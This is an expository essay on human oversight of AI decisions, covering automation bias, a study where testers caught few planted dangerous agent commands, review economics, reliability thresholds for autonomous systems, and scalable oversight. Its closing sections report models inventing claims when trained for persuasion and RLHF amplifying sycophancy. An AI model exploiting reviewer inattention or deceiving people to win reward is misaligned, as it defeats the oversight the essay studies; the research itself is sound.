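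The average is slightly unfair to the combination of person and machine. It compares the combination with whichever of the two did better alone, and experimenters identify that one after seeing the results, so luck favours it. A hospital choosing between a doctor and a machine may not know in advance which is better. Rastogi and colleagues also criticise many experiments for recruiting untrained people for expert tasks or giving them no information beyond what the model has. Such experiments leave out cases where the person knows something important that the model doesn't, so they give little idea of what an experienced doctor could add.

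Most of the AI systems in those experiments predate ChatGPT. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The two sets of studies barely overlap, so the pattern seems fairly stable. The combination did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, though this is only a correlation.

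AI agents did nearly all the work of finding papers and extracting their numbers for the 2026 analysis. Its human authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, not proof of accuracy. They rightly ask for larger independent audits.

### Doctors with and without AI

Few medical trials compare doctors alone, the machine alone, and doctors using the machine, and those that do mostly use written cases. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors five cases requiring treatment decisions. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with the usual reference works. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it, so adding a doctor made little difference to its score.

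*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) tested, in a trial with 70 clinicians, an AI system that compared its own diagnosis with the clinician's and commented on the differences. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first, and 82% if they gave their own first. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians who worked with it.

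Members of the public did much worse at identifying medical conditions with LLMs than the LLMs did alone. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) asked 1,298 people in Britain what might be wrong in a medical scenario and where they should seek care. The LLMs alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a group without an LLM. Some users hadn't given the model important details, and others hadn't picked out the right suggestion from its answers.

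All these trials used models that are now old, and newer ones might widen the machine's lead. But a written case favours the machine, because someone has already examined the patient and written down what matters. In a clinic, a doctor first has to notice signs such as shortness of breath.

Trials on real patients have shown clear benefits from AI help. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025) reported in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* that the software raised the detection rate by 12.5% without increasing unnecessary removal of tissue. The British COLO-DETECT trial, which The Hospitalist reported in March 2025, also found that doctors with AI detected more adenomas per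 procedure. Neither trial tested the software alone, and probably neither could have, since a doctor has to steer the camera. The doctor and the software do different parts of the job, unlike in the experiments where a person and a machine both make the whole decision.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias affects experts as well as beginners. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were correct only 20% of the time, and the most experienced 45%.

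People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Improving a machine can therefore make its reviewer worse at catching its errors. If a system makes 500 errors in 1,000 cases and people miss 7%, 35 errors get through. If it makes 10 errors and people miss 30%, only 3 get through, so the better system is still much safer, though less of that safety comes from the reviewer.

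Hurrying has a similar effect. In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies* (Sokolovskaya et al., 2015), five radiologists read scans at their normal speed and then about twice as fast. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and in 16 of 60 at the faster speed. The experiment was tiny and didn't involve AI, but a company that introduces AI to save time will usually want its reviewers to hurry too.

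Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Researchers studied colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four medical centres in Poland, before and after the doctors began using AI routinely. According to The Decoder, the study covered 1,443 procedures done *without* AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these procedures before the change and in 22.4% afterwards. The true drop could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to the confidence interval reported by HMP Global Learning Network. The drop remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex.

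Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune that the result surprised him and speculated that the doctors had come to rely too much on AI (Rogelberg, 2025). The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so another change during the same months, such as in their workload, could have contributed. But if the effect is real, it undermines the usual reason for keeping a doctor in the loop, which is that the doctor can take over when the machine fails.

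### Approving an AI agent's requests

The most detailed recent figures on human approval come from programming. Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user for permission before many of its actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't reading them.

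To test whether people would refuse dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the firm replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command, which would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and risky ones, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

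Anthropic also reports that people caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (about 5%). Adding a human reviewer would have raised the overall share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but the reviewer would have had to read every request in every session.

Anthropic sells the product and had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. The testers worked in an artificial environment and might have taken more care with their own files. But the environment doesn't easily explain the fall during a session, since it stayed the same throughout. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves, although its study gives little reason to think they would do it well.

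Users paid much more attention to other requests. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval before starting work. People may reject a plan simply because they dislike it, so this doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they caught. But it suggests that people do think about a decision when it comes up rarely and visibly affects what happens next.

### Ten thousand decisions a day

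Suppose an insurer's model settles 10,000 claims a day and gets 1% of them, or 100, wrong. The insurer hires people to spend a minute checking each claim, and they catch 60 of the errors and miss 40. The checks take 167 hours a day, so the insurer needs about 21 people doing nothing else for eight hours a day.

A catch rate of 60% is much higher than the 13.6% in the Claude Code study. At that lower rate, the same 21 people would catch only about 14 of 100 errors.

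This calculation also assumes that reviewers never reverse a correct decision. The model gets 9,900 claims right, and if reviewers wrongly reverse 1% of them, they add 99 errors. The insurer then has 139 errors a day, compared with 100 without review. A manager who counts only the errors that reviewers catch would miss these added errors. Review reduces the total only if reviewers wrongly reverse fewer than 60 of the 9,900 correct decisions, or about 0.6%.

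The errors a review corrects and the errors it introduces may not be equally serious. If the 60 corrected errors are wrongful refusals of cancer treatment and the 99 new ones are small overpayments, the review is well worth having. A company can judge this only if it records both kinds of error.

### When review makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks unreliable review can be worse than useless. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for a person to oversee government algorithms, and found that people can't reliably do what most of these policies expect of them. The policies also legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can adopt an algorithm that nobody would trust on its own by promising that an official will check its answers.

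The promise of human review also shifts the blame. In the bank where an officer has 14 seconds for each loan, the managers can say that a person approved every refusal. If a refusal turns out to be outrageous, they can blame the officer who signed it, though they chose the model and set the pace of work. The company that sold the model can say that the model was only meant to give advice.

Green wants to shift the duty from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all. It would also have to provide evidence that people can carry out the oversight it proposes, and submit its case to public review before using the system. The insurer would have to show how many errors its staff catch, not just say that they look at every claim.

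Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, raise a related concern about British law, which treats meaningful human involvement as a main safeguard. Laws that rely on human reviewers may be inadequate if those reviewers lack the training, time or information to question a system's output.

Green's argument is strongest where human review would be the only reason to accept a system. It's weaker where the system already makes better decisions than the people it replaces, because the case for using it doesn't depend on review, and any errors reviewers catch are a further gain. Some review also has benefits that an error count leaves out. A reviewer who hears an applicant explain that she was in hospital may learn something that was never in the data, even if he's bad at finding mistakes in a spreadsheet.

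### Designing better reviews

One way to reduce automation bias is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the machine's answer. A radiologist who has already recorded her own diagnosis has to explain to herself any difference from the software's. Disagreements then show which cases deserve another look. There is little direct evidence that this order works better. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who gave their opinion first scored 82%, slightly below those who saw the AI's opinion first, though the difference could be due to chance. Deciding first also takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the full job each time. But it keeps the reviewer in practice, which may matter more after several years than it did in a short trial.

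The insurer could also send people only the doubtful claims. Suppose the 1,000 least certain claims contain 70 of the 100 errors. Reviewers could spend five minutes on each claim instead of one and finish in 83 hours, half the original time. If the extra time lets them catch 80% of those 70 errors, they catch 56, almost as many as before. About one claim in 14 would contain an error, instead of one in 100, which should help reviewers stay alert. However, nobody would review the other 30 errors, which are in claims the model is confident about.

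Breast-cancer screening in Sweden provides the best evidence for dividing work like this. In the MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, whose results Hernström and colleagues published in 2025, software rated the risk on each X-ray. One radiologist read the low-risk X-rays, and two read the rest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every X-ray. Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the comparison group, and did 44% fewer readings. Results published in 2026 showed no increase in cancers appearing between screenings, which would have suggested that radiologists had missed some. A radiologist still read every X-ray, so the trial doesn't support leaving the low-risk ones to the software.

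Sargeant and colleagues warn that sending doubtful cases to people can be unfair. A credit model's estimates are often less certain for groups that are rare in its data, such as recent immigrants with short credit histories. If it refers 25% of immigrants to an officer but only 8% of everyone else, immigrants will wait longer, and their results will depend more on which officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues examine a version that hides the model's estimate from the officer in doubtful cases. They consider it legally safer to show the estimate with a yellow warning flag, but admit that nobody knows whether the flag leads to better decisions. A loan officer can't predict repayment better than the model unless he can find out something new about the applicant.

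An organisation rarely knows how well its reviewers work, but it can estimate this by planting errors. Airport security does so routinely, with software that inserts images of guns and knives into the X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. The insurer could mix 200 deliberately wrong decisions into its 10,000 claims. If the reviewers catch 120 of these, their catch rate is 60%. If they also find 60 real errors, there were probably about 100, so about 40 got through. Planting errors also makes errors less rare, though it adds a little over three hours' work a day. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, and they can't include types of mistake that nobody has thought of.

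None of this helps if disagreeing with the machine is too risky for the reviewer. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 50%. Albright thinks the recommendation may have protected the judges' reputations, because a judge who followed it would get less blame if the defendant was later arrested for a violent crime. Reviewers who disagree give up that protection. A loan officer who wrongly overrides the model is more exposed to personal blame than one who follows a bad recommendation, because following it is standard procedure.

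To give reviewers real power to refuse, an employer has to allow them enough time, let their refusals take effect, and not punish them for slowing the work down. It should also record what happens after each override. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that these records would be worth keeping, because only one judge in ten overrode the algorithm well. A court can't identify these judges by their confidence, but it could identify them from their records after a few hundred overrides each.

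## What would a system have to show before it could decide alone?

Before an organisation such as an insurer or a court removes human reviewers, it needs to know how often the system errs, in which cases, and what happens when it does. It might want to remove reviewers because they often fail to catch errors, but that doesn't show that the system is reliable.

Engineers have long asked this about aircraft, power stations and other *safety-critical systems*, whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, examines how machine learning could meet the standards for such systems. The report is about physical systems such as cars and medical robots, but most of its requirements make equal sense for a system that decides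 insurance claims. We add the requirement that someone must answer for harm, which makes six conditions in all.

### Six conditions

The system needs a defined *operating domain*, the range of cases and surroundings in which its owner lets it act. The insurer might limit its model to car-repair claims under $5,000. Without a limit, nobody can say which cases a test has to cover. The limit also matters because a good result in one setting may not carry over to a slightly different one. The National Academies describe a racing drone, trained by reinforcement learning, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outflew it after the track changed a little.

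Someone has to measure the system's reliability within that domain, and an overall average isn't enough. A model that gets 99% of claims right could still be wrong about every claim involving a hired car. The committee therefore wants verified accuracy across the whole domain, including the rare events that statistical learning tends to underweight.

The system must also detect cases outside its domain. A program that reads X-rays should detect when an image shows a disease absent from its training data, instead of giving the closest diagnosis it was trained on.

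The system needs a safe fallback for such cases. The insurer's model can leave an odd claim for a clerk to look at in the morning. A car can pull over, but not on a level crossing. For a patient with chest pain, waiting for a doctor is itself dangerous. Having a person on call is less useful the faster harm develops.

Monitoring has to continue after release. A program can detect unfamiliar cases only if its training data varied in all the ways that matter, and the committee points out that nobody can check this beforehand. Removing people also makes errors harder to notice. If an insurer's clerks no longer read refused claims, it learns of a wrongful refusal only when a customer complains. The insurer could have clerks decide 100 random claims a day from scratch. If the program got 1% of claims wrong, they would find about 30 errors a month, enough to notice if the rate doubled.

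Finally, a person or organization that can improve or withdraw the system has to answer for the harm its errors cause.

### Three million clean trials

Reliability is hardest to measure when failures are rare and terrible. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance at 5%:

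(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 300 such trials, the bound is about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. An insurer with 10,000 claims a day could collect that many in 300 days if it had a way to tell which decisions were wrong. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so the insurer would then need about 4.7 million trials to show the same rate.

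The bound is the highest failure rate that the record can't rule out. The true rate may be far lower, so a system could be safe for years before anyone had enough evidence to show it.

### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to safety*. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show that it was no deadlier than human drivers, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a fatal crash. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

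A real fleet will have some fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculated that researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate a death rate to within 20%. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would have to drive even farther, because deaths would be rarer. Injuries are much easier to study. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone can't establish a low death rate before the cars go on sale.

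Even 275 million miles would count in full only if they were a fair sample of future driving. If 1% of them were in snow, the evidence about snow would be 2.75 million miles, too few to rule out a death rate 100 times the human average. This is distribution shift again, and a fleet faces it whenever it enters a new city or season.

Software updates cause a similar problem. Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles a month and gets new software every month. Strictly speaking, each version has been driven at most 20 million miles, which is too few to rule out a rate of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Engineers can carry over older evidence if they have good reason to think that an update affects only parking, for example. But they have to judge what the update changed, because the mileage can't show that.

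Safety researchers have objected that Kalra and Paddock assume nothing is known about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that the task is to work out how much a driving record adds to the confidence developers already have from their other precautions. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a car has a flaw that will cause 10 deaths per 100 million miles, and that without the flaw it will almost never kill anyone. A flawed car would have a 5% chance of driving 30 million miles without a death. If the car drives that far without one, the probability that it has the flaw falls to about 0.6%. If the engineers had started at 50%, the probability would still be nearly 5%.

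That is far fewer than 275 million miles, but the conclusion depends on how confident the engineers were at the start, and the company selling the car has a strong incentive to exaggerate that confidence. According to the post, strong claims remain hard to prove.

### When to hand a case over

A system doesn't have to be reliable enough for every case if it can tell which ones to pass to a person. This is *deferral*, and in its simplest form it follows from comparing two costs. Suppose an error costs 100, a human review costs 2, and the reviewer, who decides the case afresh, is wrong 1% of the time. If *p* is the probability that the system's own answer is wrong, then:

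expected cost of deciding alone = 100 × *p*

expected cost of deferring = 2 + (100 × 0.01) = 3

The system should decide alone when *p*, its risk of error, is below 3% and defer when it is above. The threshold rises if errors cost less, review costs more, or reviewers make more mistakes. Deferred cases tend to be hard, so reviewers may well get 10% of them wrong. Deferring would then cost 12% as much as an error, and the system should decide every case with an error risk below 12%.

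The rule only works if the system's stated confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that about 2% of the answers it rates as 2% likely to be wrong are wrong. Suppose it gives that rating to 1,000 cases and decides them all alone. The expected cost is 2,000, from 20 errors, compared with 3,000 for sending them all to reviewers. If 10% are in fact wrong, the cost is 10,000. Applying the rule doesn't reveal the mistake, because the system followed it correctly using a wrong estimate. A system that overestimates its risk of error wastes money on unnecessary reviews. If it rates a 1% risk as 5%, the case goes to review at a cost of 3, when deciding alone would have cost 1 on average.

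A system's risk estimates must also be accurate for different groups of cases, not just on average. Suppose it rates 1,000 cases at a 2% risk of error, but 900 have a true risk of 1% and the other 100 a risk of 11%. That makes 9 + 11 = 20 expected errors, which matches the 2% rating. If each error counts as a loss of 100 and each deferral as a loss of 3, deciding all 1,000 cases alone gives a total loss of 2,000. Telling the groups apart and deferring the riskier 100 would reduce it to 900 + 300 = 1,200. Those 100 might all be recent immigrants or patients with a rare illness, and an overall calibration test would not show that the system was underestimating their risk.

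Once a system is in use, its calibration is most likely to fail because of distribution shift. A model estimates its risk of error from cases like those it has seen, so it can give a confident wrong answer to an unfamiliar one. The system would therefore also have to show, in separate tests, that it can detect unfamiliar cases.

### Usual and dependable success

AI agents have made very fast progress on long tasks, but the best-known measure of that progress mostly describes tasks they complete about half the time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed human experts on a set of tasks and then gave the tasks to the models. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The 80%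 horizon is the length it is predicted to complete 80% of the time.

In December 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. A month earlier, on the same task suite, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes. So between these two models, the length of task that an AI could *usually* complete rose by nearly 80%, while the length it could complete fairly dependably didn't rise at all. (The difference between 27 and 32 minutes is well within the margin of error.)

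An 80% success rate is still far too low for most high-stakes decisions. METR derives both horizons from one curve, which for Claude Opus 4.5 would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds. That number means very little, because the suite wasn't built to measure such short tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR does expect horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend.

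The measurements have become much less precise since then. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the suite has few tasks that long. By May, METR was warning that any value above 16 hours was unreliable. In November, METR researchers reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

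The tasks also differ from most high-stakes work. They come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear instructions, and can be scored automatically. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR itself acknowledges very few of its tasks are "punishing". This matters here because high-stakes decisions are punishing by definition.

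Results from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October, agents working alone succeeded at 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

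A system that does poorly on four-hour tasks may still do well on a narrow decision. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An owner who could identify the tasks at which a system always succeeds could restrict its operating domain to those. Most systems that already decide alone in high-stakes settings have been restricted in this way.

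### Driverless taxis, eye scans and repeat prescriptions

Three American examples differ a great deal in how they handle a doubtful case and in how soon anyone would notice an error.

| | Waymo taxis | LumineticsCore eye screening | Doctronic prescription renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Approved areas of certain cities | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease | Repeat prescriptions for about 190 common drugs in Utah |
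| Fallback | Ask remote staff, or stop | Refer the patient to an eye specialist | Refer the patient to a doctor |
| When an error shows | Usually at once | Often at the next yearly screening | After days or months, if anyone connects the harm with the drug |

Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Most of the researchers work for Waymo, but the journal is peer-reviewed, and American companies have to report such crashes to the government. By September 2025 the cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. At the average human rate, one would expect only 1.4 deaths over that distance, so a fleet no safer than people would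 have had a 25% chance of no deaths. The record to that date is therefore good evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths.

The cars also get help from remote staff. When a car's software has low confidence in what to do, it can send them a question, and they give advice but don't steer. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 of these staff were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars. That is one person for about 43 cars, which is enough only if the cars rarely need help at the same time.

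On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing, and the company suspended its service. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, concludes from Reuters' reporting that Waymo's remote staff were overwhelmed. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with no working traffic lights that day, but that some asked for confirmation first, and that the surge of requests caused delays.

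If 3,000 cars each need one minute of human help every two hours, they keep about 25 people busy. If each needs it every ten minutes, they keep about 300 busy. The deferral rule above gives review a fixed penalty of 2, which is reasonable when one car needs help but too low when a thousand are waiting. Stopping was also a safe fallback for the passengers, but not for anyone behind them waiting for an ambulance. A company could test every car thoroughly and still miss this failure, because it only appears when many cars defer at once.

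LumineticsCore performs a much easier task. Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. An assistant in an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in a year, with no doctor reading the images. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in April 2018 under its earlier name, IDx-DR. In the trial behind that decision, which Abràmoff and colleagues published the same year, the software detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others.

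Suppose 1,000 patients take the test and 100 have the disease. The software catches 87 and misses 13. It also sends 84 healthy people to a specialist and clears 816, so about 1.6% of the people it clears are ill. A 13% miss rate is easier to accept here than in a braking system, where it would be unacceptable, because this disease usually develops slowly, the patient should be back in a year, and many people with diabetes don't get their eyes examined at all. Earlier American studies had found that eye doctors using an ophthalmoscope, a hand-held or head-mounted viewing instrument, caught as few as a third of such cases. The company that makes the software has also accepted liability for its diagnoses, which few AI developers do.

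The evidence for automated prescribing is thinner. In January 2026, Politico reported that Utah had allowed Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval, under a state programme that suspends certain rules for experiments. The programme excludes painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Doctronic's malpractice insurance covers the AI system, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs.

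Checking 250 renewals can establish only a little. Even if the doctors find no errors, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the error rate at 1.2%, which would mean 1,200 errors a year in a class with 100,000 annual renewals. Doctronic also told the state that its system's treatment plans had matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That is 4 disagreements, and the true rate could still be as high as 1.8%. Urgent care is also a different task, because a patient with a sore throat has come about a problem, while the danger in a renewal is that something has changed and nobody has mentioned it. Many errors would be harmless, and delay also puts patients at risk if they run out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment. Even so, a sensible pilot would keep checking random renewals long after the 250th.

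### Guarantees or human error rates?

None of these systems comes with a guarantee, and some critics think this should disqualify them. Carchidi argues that even the most capable models can't be trusted to operate unsupervised where failures would harm people. He wants a system to be accurate and to give the same output whenever it gets the same input. He cites the defence analyst Mary Cummings, who thinks generative AI meets neither requirement and is unsuitable for any safety-critical system, including weapons. Cummings also blames the way companies developed it, taking it almost straight from the laboratory to the public, whereas military drones went through 30 years of research and development.

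The National Academies compare the best image-recognition program they cite, which gets 97.0% of pictures right on a standard test, with safety-critical systems, which commonly need an error rate of one in a billion. They don't think existing machine-learning methods alone can close that gap. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, however. In aviation, one in a billion refers to catastrophic failures per hour of flight, while the image test counts mislabelled pictures, which don't necessarily cause such failures.

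For this reason, the committee wants engineers to make the whole system safer than its parts, for example by adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If a camera, a radar and a lidar each miss 3% of obstacles independently, all three will miss the same one about once in 37,000 times. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because a snowstorm could blind all three at once. If that happens once in 10,000 times, adding more sensors that snow also blinds can't bring the failure rate below that.

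Carchidi places more hope in *symbolic AI*, which works from rules and facts that people have written down. In a 2024 test of planning how to stack blocks, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems but only 23.6% of those that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a symbolic planner, solved them all. Carchidi wants the US government to spend $1.5 billion over five years on combining the two approaches. The o1-preview score is far out of date, but he is right that a rising average isn't a guarantee. The planner, though, guarantees a correct plan only if the description of the blocks is correct, and in a hospital or on a road, producing that description requires machine learning.

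The usual reply is that people offer no guarantee either. At 25 miles an hour, the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles works out to about 270 deaths per billion hours of driving, roughly 270 times what the aviation standard allows. If driverless cars could halve the death rate, each year spent waiting for a guarantee would mean about 16,000 avoidable American deaths at 2013 levels. On this view, a system should be allowed to decide once it makes fewer serious errors than the people it would replace.

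That is a good argument, but a lot depends on which people the system is compared with. Alcohol played a part in 41% of the fatal crashes that Kalra and Paddock describe. Without those crashes, the benchmark would fall to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles, and a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 470 million miles without a death to show that it was safer. The comparison also has to cover the same roads, weather and hours, because otherwise a self-driving taxi that avoids blizzards will look safer than drivers who have to go out in them.

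Even at the same error rate, a program's errors can also be more concentrated than people's. A thousand doctors who each get 1% of prescriptions wrong will mostly make different mistakes, and a pharmacist or another doctor may catch some of them. One program with the same error rate might be wrong about every patient who takes a particular pair of drugs, in every clinic in the state, until somebody notices. Human decisions don't carry this risk, so a system that only matches the human error rate is probably worse overall.

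The standard should depend mainly on what the system would replace. Engineers can already verify existing aircraft control software far more strictly than any neural network, so replacing it with something only as reliable as a human pilot would be a step backwards. For a diabetic whose clinic has no eye specialist, the alternative to an imperfect test may be no test, so insisting on an error rate of one in a billion could leave the patient untested. A loan model falls between these cases. The bank's loan officers make many mistakes, but the bank can keep them while it collects three years of repayments on the model's decisions.

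## Can people supervise systems more capable than themselves?

A bank can find out how good a loan model is by waiting three years for the repayments, even if none of its officers could have matched the model's predictions. Often no such outcomes are recorded, or they would arrive too late to be useful. People then have to judge the work itself, even though the system may be better at it than they are. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people supervise systems whose work they cannot check unaided. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the expense of frequent human evaluation as another reason to want such methods.

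Most of these methods depend on the premise that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Finding the two prime factors of 10,403 by hand takes a while, but multiplying 101 by 103 to confirm them takes seconds. Formal proof is the clearest case, because the proof checker Lean can verify even a proof that no living mathematician could have found. People only have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant.

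Suppose a government asks an AI system how to keep state pensions affordable for the next 40 years. An economist can check the plan's arithmetic and notice if it spends the same money twice. But to judge whether raising the retirement age in 2041 is better than raising taxes in 2035, she needs her own forecasts of births, wages and migration, and a view of what older people are owed. By then she has done much of the work of writing a plan herself. And if the system is better at this than she is, she will be checking its forecasts against worse ones.

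### When checking is no longer easy

A minister who approves a pension plan won't see the results for 40 years, so she loses the simplest way of learning which advisers to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people got helpful hints from an AI assistant and others got unhelpful ones. Among people who received feedback on the outcomes, reliance on unhelpful hints fell from 29% to 4%, while reliance on helpful ones hardly changed. Without feedback, there was no such fall. People could still partly tell good advice from bad without it, since an assistant that argued with them in conversation persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right, but it also persuaded them 48% of the time when it was wrong.

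AI systems can also produce more work than people can read. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The Decoder reported that human code review has become a bottleneck there. If reviewers keep up by reading faster or reading less, they will miss more.

Human supervision fails most badly when a system has learned to produce whatever convinces the person checking it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that factors that made AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. The most persuasive prompt encouraged models to use information, but it lowered the share of true claims from the most persuasive models.

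Training can strengthen the effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for how far they shifted a listener's belief. In games with stubborn listeners, a model invented about one claim per game before this training and more than six after 100 training steps. Lying was not rewarded directly, but inventing facts helped the models shift beliefs and so earned them more reward.

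### Feedback that rewards persuasion

Ordinary training on human ratings can come close to rewarding persuasion, though few developers do so on purpose. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward usually comes from a second network, the reward model, trained to imitate people's ratings. If the raters tend to overrate confident or flattering answers, the reward model learns to overrate them too.

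Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with a user whatever the facts. It depends on the answers the model already gives. If those that agree with the user's stated belief earn a higher average reward than those that don't, training pushes the model towards agreement. To a first approximation:

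change in the share of agreeing answers = *k* × *s* × (1 − *s*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for disagreeing)

Here *s* is the current share of answers that agree with the user, and *k* measures how strongly the training follows the reward. Suppose 40% of a model's answers endorse a user's mistaken belief, these earn 0.2 more reward on average than the others, and *k* is 1. The share then rises by 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 5 percentage points. A small bias among raters is therefore enough to increase agreement, and further training increases it more. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement just large enough to prevent this increase. That may well work for sycophancy, but someone must first have identified the bias.

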